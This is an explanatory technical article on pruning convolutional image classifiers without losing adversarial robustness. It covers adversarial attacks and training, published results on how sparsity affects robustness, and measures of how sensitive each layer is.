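# Pruning neural networks without losing adversarial robustness: layer sensitivity as a guide to what can be removed

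## Pruning, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Pruning makes a trained neural network smaller by removing some of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers prune networks to fit them into phones and cameras, save energy, or get answers sooner. The practice goes back to the late 1980s. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers and found broad agreement that several methods can compress a network substantially with little or no loss of accuracy.

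Accuracy here means accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker can also alter an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies it. Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to such alterations, but pruning can then remove some of that resistance. Adversarial pruning methods try to shrink a network while keeping its resistance, and *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) counts 26 of them. Some of these methods let the amount of pruning vary by layer, because some layers can lose most of their weights without harm and others cannot.

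Most of the experiments use convolutional networks that classify images. A colour image enters such a network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the channels it receives, and each filter produces one new channel for the next layer. The experiments usually use VGG-16 and ResNets, two standard network designs, and test them on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

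### Pruning as a search for a mask

Call the network before any removal the dense network, and write its $p$ weights as a list $\theta$. A mask $m$ is a list of $p$ zeros and ones. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written $\theta \odot m$, sets a weight to zero wherever the mask has a zero. The sparsity $s$ is the share of the network's weights that the mask removes, so $k = p(1-s)$ weights remain. Pruning is then the problem of finding the mask that does the least damage:

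$$m^* \in \arg\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0 \le k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image and $y_i$ is its correct class. $L$ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability, and $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network of useful size. A single layer of 576 weights already allows about $10^{172}$ different masks that keep half of them. Pruning whole channels involves fewer decisions, but there are still too many combinations to search. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) reports 4,224 channels in VGG-16's convolutional layers, which makes $2^{4224}$ possible selections. Considering the weights one at a time doesn't work either, because the harm from removing one depends on which others have been removed. Gradient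 descent, the standard tool for training, can't choose the mask directly because it moves in small steps and each mask entry must be either zero or one. Every practical method therefore replaces the problem with an easier one.

Magnitude pruning, the oldest replacement still in wide use, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It assumes that a small weight contributes little to the output. This is only roughly true, since a small weight can multiply a large incoming signal, but the method takes almost no computation and needs no data. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to whole filters, removing those whose weights had the smallest sums of absolute values.

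Engineers usually train the dense network, choose and apply a pruning mask, and then fine-tune, which means training the surviving weights further to recover lost accuracy. Of the 26 methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues, 15 follow this order. Six look for a sparse network first and then train it, and five prune during training, often restoring some weights as they remove others. A method may also repeat pruning and fine-tuning in several smaller rounds, but the survey reports negligible differences between this and pruning in one go.

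### What to remove, and from which layers

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in a layer. It allows more choice in what to remove and tends to preserve more accuracy than structured pruning at equal sparsity, but ordinary processors gain little speed because the remaining weights are scattered among zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels and leaves a smaller dense network, which is why *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) credits it with realistic acceleration.

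Pruning also requires a choice of how to spread the removals over the layers. The simplest rule removes the same share of weights from each layer, say 90%. The alternative applies one global threshold to all the weights in the network, so each layer's share depends on the sizes of its weights. If the weights of one layer average 0.1 in absolute value and those of another average 0.01, a global threshold of 0.02 would keep most of the first layer's weights and remove most of the second's, regardless of how removing them affects the network's performance.

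Using ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Blalock and colleagues found that global pruning gave higher accuracy for a fixed number of remaining weights, while pruning every layer equally gave higher accuracy for a fixed amount of arithmetic. A likely reason is that a global threshold removes many weights from large layers that need little computation. The literature they reviewed also tends to favour choosing a share to suit each layer over pruning all layers equally. The survey of adversarial pruning uses "global" loosely, to include methods that deliberately set a different pruning ratio for each layer.

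### Half the channels, half the weights, half the arithmetic

"Half pruned" can describe very different networks. For example, a network might have two consecutive convolutional layers with 3 × 3 windows. Layer A has 4 input channels and 8 filters, so it holds 4 × 8 × 9 = 288 weights. Layer B takes A's 8 output channels as input and also has 8 filters, so it holds 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 weights.

Removing half the filters of each layer leaves layer A with 4 filters and 144 weights, half of what it had. Layer B also loses half its filters, and each remaining filter loses half its inputs because A no longer produces them. Layer B therefore keeps 4 × 4 × 9 = 144 of its 576 weights, a quarter. The pruning ratio, counted in channels, is 50% in both layers, while the sparsity of the two layers together is 67%.

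Arithmetic requires a separate count. A layer applies each weight once at every position of its output, so its number of operations is its number of weights times the height and width of that output. Papers report this number in FLOPs, where one FLOP often means one multiplication and one addition. If A's output measures 20 × 20 and B's measures 10 × 10, the dense pair needs 115,200 operations for A and 57,600 for B. The pruned pair needs 57,600 and 14,400, a FLOPs reduction of 58%.

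| What goes | Channels removed | Sparsity | FLOPs reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the filters of A and of B | 50% | 67% | 58% |
| Half the single weights of A and of B | none | 50% | 50%, on paper |
| The same number of single weights, all from B | none | 50% | 25%, on paper |

Setting weights to zero saves computation only if the software or chip skips the zeros. An ordinary dense routine still multiplies by them.

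In real networks too, the share of weights removed can differ from the share of FLOPs saved. Li and colleagues halved the filters in VGG-16's first layer and in its last six convolutional layers. The last five of those layers each lost 75% of their FLOPs. The whole network lost 64% of its weights but only 34% of its FLOPs, because the late layers hold many weights but apply them to maps of only 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 positions. Their lighter pruning of ResNet-110 removed just 2.3% of the weights but saved 15.9% of the FLOPs, because it took filters from early layers with few weights and large maps. A heavier pruning of ResNet-110 cut FLOPs by 38.6% but measured running time by only 21.8%.

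Published pruning figures need some care because papers define and calculate them differently. Blalock and colleagues found that "pruned" meant the share removed in some papers and the share left in others. They also found FLOP counts for the same dense network, AlexNet, that ranged from 371 million to 1,500 million. Some papers use "pruning ratio" for the sparsity of the whole network.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

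An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. In most work on pruning, the attacker may raise or lower each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most $\epsilon$. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for each colour channel.

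Changes this small can matter because they add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. An attacker who shifts each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so if $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the sum changes by about 4.8. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically change the sum by about 0.09 if all the weights had the same magnitude.

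The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, finds such a direction in one calculation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells for each pixel whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and moves every pixel by the full budget accordingly:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the best attack. The gradient describes the loss only near the starting image, and a full-sized step may go beyond that region.

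Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ clips every pixel both to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid range from 0 to 1 (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*). *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setting for training on CIFAR-10, with ten steps of 2/255 and an $\epsilon$ of 8/255. Four steps in one direction reach this limit, and the remaining six let the attack change direction.

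AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks causes an error. Researchers now prefer AutoAttack for final measurements because a single badly tuned attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

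Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the percentage of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy can only overestimate the classifier's robustness within that budget, because a better attack might find errors that the first one missed.

### Adversarial training

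The standard defence is to train on the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The attacker in the inner problem looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most, while the trainer in the outer problem looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. The quantity in brackets is the robust loss. Training alternates between the two problems by running PGD against the current weights for each batch of images, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the images that PGD returned. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

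PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, without outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones, which may make them harder to prune.

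Some trainers mix clean and altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight, with FGSM as the attack, and the error rate on FGSM examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. TRADES, a loss that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, divides the task differently:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

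Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network assigns to an image. The cross-entropy term CE trains the network to classify clean images correctly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the probabilities change when the attacker alters the image, regardless of the correct class. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL term relative to CE. A larger $\beta$ makes the probabilities more stable under attack but usually lowers clean accuracy.

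### The robust pruning objective

Pruning for robustness combines the two problems. The loss in the mask search becomes the worst-case loss over the allowed changes to each image:

$$m^* \in \arg\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0 \le k}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The search has all the difficulties of ordinary pruning, and it also requires attacking the pruned network that each candidate mask produces, because the input changes that most harm the dense network may not be the ones that most harm the pruned network. The formula also compares masks with the weights held fixed. Fine-tuning later changes the weights, so even the exact solution might not give the most robust final network.

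Plain magnitude pruning of an adversarially trained network doesn't use this objective to choose the mask, so only the training before pruning and the fine-tuning after it account for robustness. That can be enough on an easy task. Dangarikar and Merkel trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST, removed the smallest 80% of its weights under a global threshold, and retrained it. Clean accuracy stayed at 98.3%, and robust accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.3 fell from 91.2% to 89.6%, a drop not much larger than the variation between their five runs. A result on MNIST is weak evidence, though, because very simple models classify its digits almost perfectly.

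Networks trained on CIFAR-10 tolerate less pruning. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) started from an adversarially trained VGG-16 with 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy, measured with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. Magnitude pruning to 90% sparsity, followed by fine-tuning, reduced these to 78.8% and 47.7%. At 99% sparsity they fell to 63.2% and 34.1%, a loss of about a quarter of the original clean accuracy and a third of the robust accuracy.

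## Why removing weights can weaken robustness

In *HYDRA*, magnitude pruning reduced a VGG-16's robust accuracy by a larger proportion than its clean accuracy, at both 90% and 99% sparsity. One possible reason is that a robust classifier needs more parameters than one that is only accurate. Another is that the weight patterns that make a network easy to prune also make it react strongly to a few particular changes in its input. However, some researchers have found that removing a moderate share of the weights makes a network harder to attack.

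### Capacity

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. An accurate classifier only needs boundaries that separate images of different classes, but a robust one also needs those boundaries to be far enough from the images that no change within the perturbation budget can move an image across one.

Keeping that distance can require a more complicated boundary. Suppose that an image has only two pixel values, that class A contains the images (0.45, 0) and (0.45, 1), and that class B contains (0.55, 0.5). A straight line where the first value equals 0.5 classifies all three correctly. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.1 can turn the class A images into (0.55, 0) and (0.55, 1). Any straight boundary that keeps both of these on A's side also puts their midpoint, the class B image (0.55, 0.5), on A's side. No straight line is therefore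 robust here, although a bent one is. Most of the networks in this field use ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The boundaries of such a network are made of straight pieces, and its units create the bends between them, so a network with fewer units can form fewer bends.

Mądry and colleagues made this argument in 2017 and supported it by adversarially training networks of several sizes. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) summarizes their work as showing that, on MNIST, a network that already classifies clean digits about as well as any may have to become four times as large to be strongly robust. Ye and colleagues then asked whether pruning could avoid this need for a larger network. They compared versions of one network that differed only in width, the number of filters in each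 layer.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1, ordinary training | 98.25% | 0% |
| Width 1, adversarial training | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Width 4, adversarially trained while being pruned to width 1 | 96.22% | 89.41% |

The small network's score of 11.35% is what a network would get by labeling every image "one", with or without an attack, because 1,135 of the 10,000 digits in MNIST's test set are ones. Adversarial training had apparently pushed the small network into giving a constant answer. At the same final size, the network that started four times as wide kept nearly all its clean accuracy and resisted most attacks. Starting from width 8 produced the best small network.

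These results support a narrower claim than the usual capacity argument. The pruned network has as few filters as the small network that failed, so a small network can evidently hold a robust solution. Adversarial training did not reach one in the small network, even when it began with the starting weights of the corresponding part of the large network. Ye and colleagues contrast this with ordinary training, where Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that training a small network from scratch can work as well as pruning a large one to the same shape.

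In their experiments on CIFAR images, adversarially trained VGG-16 networks of half and a quarter of the normal size had lower clean and robust accuracy than the full network. Adversarial training also left fewer weights near zero than ordinary training did. Magnitude pruning relies on the network having weights small enough to do without, so pruning an adversarially trained network to the same sparsity probably removes more of the weights it needs.

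### A few sensitive directions

Two networks with the same number of weights can differ in how those weights are arranged. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which a few filters or directions dominate each layer. Such networks are easy to compress because the rest of each layer contributes little.

A layer can be written as a matrix $W$ with $h$ rows, each holding the incoming weights of one unit or filter. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, shifting each input by up to $\epsilon$ changes a unit's sum by at most $\epsilon$ times the total of the absolute weights in its row. The layer can therefore magnify the change by at most the largest of these row totals, written $\|W\|_\infty$.

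To measure how easily the layer would lose whole filters, collect the row sums in a list $\nu$, and let $\nu_k$ be the same list with everything except its $k$ largest entries set to zero. The relative error

$$\tau = \frac{\|\nu - \nu_k\|_1}{\|\nu\|_1}$$

is the share of the total that disappears. A layer is compressible if a small $k$ already gives a small $\tau$. Barsbey and colleagues also define a spread $\beta$, which is zero when the $k$ largest entries are equal and approaches one when the largest dwarfs the $k$-th. For example, the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both lose 14% of their total when only two entries remain, but their spreads are 0.8 and 0.

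The total size of the layer's weights also matters, since doubling every weight doubles every row sum. The theory measures this size by the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and separates it from the effect of concentration:

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\tau_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r}+h\tau_r}{k_\nu}\,\|W\|_F$$

The subscript $\nu$ marks the quantities for the row sums, and $r$ marks the same quantities for the weights inside each row. With the size held constant, the bound rises as fewer rows dominate (a smaller $k_\nu$) and as the spread among those rows grows. It falls when each row has fewer large weights (a smaller $k_r$). This is a first sign that removing single weights may affect robustness differently from removing whole filters.

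A similar bound applies to attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change rather than the change to each pixel. A matrix stretches its input by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. With $k$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ now describing the list of singular values,

$$\sigma_1 \le \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\|W\|_F$$

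Each of the $k$ largest singular values is at least $(1-\beta)\sigma_1$, so their sum is at least $k(1-\beta)\sigma_1$. By the definition of $\tau$, this sum is a share $1-\tau$ of the sum of all singular values, which is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_F$. Rearranging gives the bound.

An upper bound only shows how sensitive a layer could be. The paper's appendix adds a lower bound, $\sigma_1 \ge \sqrt{(1-h\tau^2)/k}\;\|W\|_F$, which shows that a layer must be sensitive when a few singular values dominate. Take a layer with 100 singular values and a Frobenius norm of 10. If the singular values are all equal, each is 1, and the layer doesn't amplify any change to its input. If four of them hold 95% of the total, the largest must be at least 4.3, and an attacker who finds the corresponding input direction can make a change that the layer amplifies more than fourfold.

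Over several layers the stretching can multiply, but only if the direction that one layer magnifies is also one that the next layer magnifies. Barsbey and colleagues include an alignment factor of at most 1 between neighbouring layers to account for this. The result is a bound $\hat{L}$ on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. For a problem with two classes and a standard loss they obtain

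$$\text{robust loss} \le \text{clean loss} + \epsilon\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|$$

where $C$ holds the weights of the final classifying layer. In a small network trained to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, the bound overestimated the gap between the two losses by about a factor of ten. It still tracked the gap closely as they varied the network's compressibility, with a correlation of 0.947. The bound is therefore better suited to comparing networks than to predicting the loss of any one of them.

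### Experiments on compressible networks

To separate concentration from weight size, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, added a penalty that concentrated its singular values, and reset the layer to the same Frobenius norm after every training step. A stronger penalty made the network easier to compress and much easier to attack. As the theory predicts, the adversarial changes to 100 images lined up with a few dominant directions in the compressible network, but spread over all of the 20 leading directions in a comparable CIFAR-10 network without the penalty. PGD converged on a dominant direction within six steps, and an attack that used only the network's outputs found one after about 200.

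Compressibility can greatly reduce robustness while barely changing clean accuracy. One experiment fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image classifier built mainly from attention layers, on photographs of house numbers. Adding a penalty that favoured a few dominant rows reduced clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 88.1%, but robust accuracy at a quarter of the usual attack budget fell from 38.4% to 15.5%. In other networks, adversarial training raised robust accuracy overall but left the relative harm from compressibility about the same. The harm also carried over to new tasks. A ResNet-18 made compressible on CIFAR-100 remained easier to attack after its layers were frozen and only a new final layer was trained for CIFAR-10.

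Universal adversarial examples, which are single changes that fool the network on many different images, offer a sharper test of the explanation. Large weights alone should make a network easier to attack image by image, whereas a few dominant directions should let an attacker find one change that works on almost any image. As predicted, Barsbey and colleagues found that raising the Frobenius norm weakened the network only against ordinary attacks, while raising compressibility weakened it against universal ones too.

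Most of these experiments compare networks before any pruning. They show that training a network to be easy to prune makes it easier to attack, but they don't show that removing weights itself reduces robustness. Setting weights to zero can never raise a layer's largest row sum. However, a pruned layer may keep its existing sensitivity while losing filters that carried useful information about the image, and fine-tuning may then enlarge the remaining weights. Barsbey and colleagues did find that when they removed filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even if the fine-tuning included adversarial examples.

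They also pruned two adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one of them trained to be compressible. Before pruning, the ordinary network was more accurate and more robust, and the compressible one never matched that starting point at any pruning ratio. But as the pruning ratio rose, the ordinary network deteriorated quickly, while the compressible one deteriorated considerably less. An engineer who needs a small network may therefore accept some loss of robustness before pruning to avoid a larger loss after it.

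Their proposed remedy changes how the pruning spreads over the layers. It works as follows:

1. Choose one target for the relative error $\tau$ and apply it to every layer.
2. In each layer, find the smallest number of filters that keeps the error within the target, and remove the rest.
3. Add up the removals over the network, and adjust the target until the total comes as close as possible to the desired pruning ratio.

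With a target of removing at most 15% of each layer's total filter norm, a layer with filter norms (10, 2, 1, 1) would lose its two smallest filters, which hold 14% of the total. A layer with four equal filters would lose none, because each holds 25%. Pruning both layers by half would remove two filters from each. Training also penalised differences in size among the largest 5% of each layer's filters, which reduces the spread $\beta$ without making the network harder to compress.

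Together these changes preserved more clean and robust accuracy than the usual procedure. Since both improved, part of the benefit may come from not cutting any layer down to a bottleneck. The error target uses only the sizes of the weights, so it can show that a layer has no small filters to remove, but not whether the small filters in another layer matter for robustness.

### Rounding weights instead of removing them

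Quantization shrinks a network by storing each weight, and often each intermediate value, with fewer bits. It keeps all the connections but rounds their weights. If the weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, eight bits allow 256 levels about 0.004 apart, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.002. Four bits allow only 16 levels, and the largest rounding error rises to 0.033.

Each layer passes on the error it receives and adds its own. If every layer can stretch a disturbance by a factor of 1.5, an error from the first layer can grow almost sixtyfold over the next ten. An attacker's change grows through the same layers, so limiting how much each layer can stretch its input helps against both errors and attacks. Rounding intermediate values can also wipe out a very small change before it spreads, but it makes a quantized network's robustness easy to overestimate. A rounded function is flat between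 its levels, so its gradient there is zero, and a gradient attack such as PGD may fail even though harmful changes exist.

Barsbey and colleagues recommend combining moderate pruning with other compression methods, such as quantization, rather than relying on heavy pruning alone. They did not test quantized networks, but cite a review for support, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023). One framework described in the review, Adversarially Trained Model Compression, performs pruning, quantization and adversarial training together. The developers of several such combined methods concluded that compression can preserve robustness if the procedure takes robustness into account, and that naive compression may reduce it.

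### Pruning naturally trained networks

A naturally trained network, meaning one trained only on clean images, has little robustness, and pruning can remove a good part of it. Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) pruned channels from several such networks as a baseline for their own method in *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, the first version of the paper that introduced MRPF. They chose the channels by the Taylor criterion, which uses gradients to estimate how much each channel matters to the loss, and then fine-tuned the networks on clean images.

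| Network and dataset | FLOPs reduction | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under PGD, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 84.03% | 78.10% → 75.32% | 17.15% → 11.86% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.05% | 92.11% → 92.19% | 12.45% → 6.41% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64.14% | 93.76% → 92.01% | 15.28% → 9.61% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 84.03% | 62.40% → 56.29% | 8.28% → 8.67% |

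After pruning, the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 lost less than 4% of its clean accuracy but 31% of its robust accuracy. The ResNet-18 lost about half its robust accuracy and none of its clean accuracy, so checking only clean accuracy would have missed the damage. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, robust accuracy rose slightly while clean accuracy fell by six points. When Bai and colleagues chose the channels by magnitude instead, robust accuracy dropped to 6.01%.

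The PGD accuracies for CIFAR-10 use a budget of 8/255, and those for the other two datasets apparently use 2/255. The CIFAR-10 accuracies look too high. Barsbey and colleagues tested a naturally trained vision transformer, which is also an attention-based classifier, and its accuracy was 11.1% at 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Bai and colleagues' appendix gives a PGD step of one twentieth of the budget, although their main text gives a larger one. With the smaller step, the attack can reach the edge of the budget only if all 20 steps go in the same direction. Such an attack would miss some errors in both the dense and the pruned networks, so the comparison between them is more informative than the accuracies themselves.

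### Does sparsity ever help?

The best-known case for a benefit comes from Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. They argued that a suitable amount of sparsity makes a deep network more robust and that too much makes it less so. Their theory starts from a known guarantee. Let $g_{\hat y}(x)$ be the score of the class that the network predicts for an image, $g_j(x)$ the score of another class, and $L_j$ the greatest rate at which the difference between the two can change near the image. Then no change to the image smaller than

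$$\gamma = \min_{j \ne \hat y} \frac{g_{\hat y}(x) - g_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can alter the prediction. Guo and colleagues proved that an upper bound on the average value of $L_j$ falls as the share of removed weights rises, provided that each weight's removal is random and independent of the others.

Removing weights can also shrink the fraction's numerator, the difference between the scores. A network with no weights left would have an $L_j$ of zero but also no difference between its classes. Halving every weight in the final layer halves both quantities and leaves $\gamma$ unchanged. The theorem shows how sparsity could help a network that keeps its scores well apart, which is consistent with a benefit at moderate sparsity and harm beyond it. It does not establish that a network pruned by magnitude and then fine-tuned will keep its scores well apart.

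Guo and colleagues experimented on naturally trained networks. Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, report that the sparse versions were consistently more robust to FGSM than the dense ones, but point out that the experiments covered only one perturbation budget and one pruning method. A gain against FGSM can disappear under a stronger attack such as PGD. When Bai and colleagues cut a ResNet-18's FLOPs by 51.6%, its accuracy rose from 40.02% to 49.19% under FGSM but fell from 12.45% to 10.78% under PGD.

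Merkle and colleagues set out to test the claim more thoroughly, with four network designs, nine ways of pruning, and sparsities up to about 98%. They used PGD and two slower attacks that search for the smallest successful change: the Carlini–Wagner attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the change, and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which limits the number of altered pixels. Their ResNet-18, naturally trained on ten classes of ImageNet photographs and pruned by a global magnitude threshold, gave these results at the largest budget for each attack:

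| Sparsity | Clean | PGD, 1/255 | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge, 170 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.57% | 34.77% | 21.64% | 27.66% |
| 50% | 86.21% | 37.73% | 24.30% | 31.02% |
| 75% | 86.58% | 34.69% | 18.75% | 26.44% |
| 87.5% | 86.82% | 25.78% | 14.69% | 18.28% |
| 93.75% | 86.01% | 15.78% | 9.22% | 10.23% |

At 50% sparsity, the network did about three points better than the dense network against every attack in the table, but slightly worse at weaker Carlini–Wagner budgets. Beyond 75% sparsity, the losses in robustness are much larger than the earlier gains, and they do not show up in clean accuracy. At 93.75% sparsity, the network classified clean images slightly better than the dense one but resisted PGD less than half as often.

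The gains at 50% held up under attacks stronger than FGSM, but sparsity may not have caused them. Merkle and colleagues attacked only 256 images per ResNet-18, so three points amount to about eight images in each of their five runs. Their nine groups of dense ResNet-18s differed only in their random starting weights, yet their average clean accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 86.3%. Robust accuracy probably varies by a similar amount. They also retrained each network to convergence after every round of pruning, so the sparse networks received more training than the dense one. A dense network with the same extra training would have been a fairer comparison.

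Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, however, networks with whole filters removed often did better than the dense network, even at higher pruning ratios. Merkle and colleagues could not explain this exception. They suggest more generally that light pruning may remove parts of the network that respond to kinds of input rarely seen in training, which attacks are thought to exploit, but they did not test this idea.

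The attack budgets are a more serious limitation. Merkle and colleagues tested PGD only up to 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A good attack at 8/255 leaves a naturally trained network with almost no accuracy, so a gain of a few points at 1/255 would not make it robust in the usual sense. Merkle and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and neither did Guo and colleagues, whose paper predates it. Barsbey and colleagues did run it on ResNet-18, and confirmed that concentrating a layer's weights in a few filters harms robustness.

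In their review, Pavlitska and colleagues describe work by Liao and colleagues in which sparse weights made adversarially trained networks more robust. Bai and colleagues cite Jordao and Pedrini's *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) and Guo and colleagues for the more modest claim that retraining after pruning can offset some of the damage.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating all sparsity alike. The bound on row sums falls when each row has fewer large weights but rises when fewer rows dominate. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on networks trained to concentrate their weights in a few rows. Adding an L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights towards zero wherever they are, made up for the loss of robustness. It did not do so when they concentrated the singular values instead.

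## Measuring how sensitive each layer is

Module Robustness Sensitivity (MRS) is an attempt to measure how much robustness a network would lose if filters were removed from one layer. The sizes of the layer's weights show only how easily it would lose filters. MRS is the rise in loss on adversarial examples when one layer's weights change slightly in a harmful direction and the rest of the network stays the same. The idea grew out of research on ordinary accuracy, where the change to the layer was much larger.

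### Rewinding a layer

One test, from *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), resets a single layer of a trained network to the random weights it had before training, then measures performance without retraining. A harsher version gives the layer new random weights. The layer is "ambient" if performance barely falls and "critical" otherwise.

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which borrows the test, summarizes its earlier results on common image classifiers. The weights of the later layers tended to change a lot during training, yet resetting them to their early or even initial values did little harm. How much a layer's weights change in training is therefore a poor guide to how much the network depends on that layer.

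In *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019) turned the test into a measure called module criticality. A module is a part of the network, such as a layer, and its criticality depends on the shape of the valley in the loss between its initial and final weights. They found that the measure could explain why some network designs do better than others on new data, which earlier measures had failed to do.

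### Module Robust Criticality

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, adapted the idea to robustness. They used the robust loss instead of the ordinary one, and the worst small change to a layer's weights instead of a return to the starting values. Their Module Robust Criticality (MRC) for layer $i$ is

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho\,\|\theta^{(i)}\|}R\big(\theta^{(i)}+\Delta\big)-R\big(\theta^{(i)}\big)$$

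where $\theta^{(i)}$ is the list of the layer's weights and $R$ is the robust loss when all the other layers stay as they are. The norm $\|\theta^{(i)}\|$ is the layer's Frobenius norm. Zhu and colleagues set the limit $\rho$ to 0.1, so a layer with a norm of 20 may change by at most 2. (They write this limit as $\epsilon$, which can cause confusion with the attacker's perturbation budget.)

The limit is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights has little meaning in a ReLU network. Doubling the input of a ReLU unit doubles its output, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. Suppose both layers start with a norm of 10. An absolute limit of 1 would allow a 10% change to each. After the rescaling, the norms are 100 and 1, and the same limit would allow a 1% change to the first layer and a 100%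 change to the second. The scores would therefore differ even though the function is the same.

With a relative limit, the allowed changes scale with the layer's weights. Every allowed change $\Delta$ to the original first layer corresponds to an allowed change $10\Delta$ to the rescaled one, and both produce the same function and the same robust loss. The maximum is therefore the same too. A relative limit thus allows comparisons between layers whose weights differ in scale, but it doesn't correct for differences in the number of weights.

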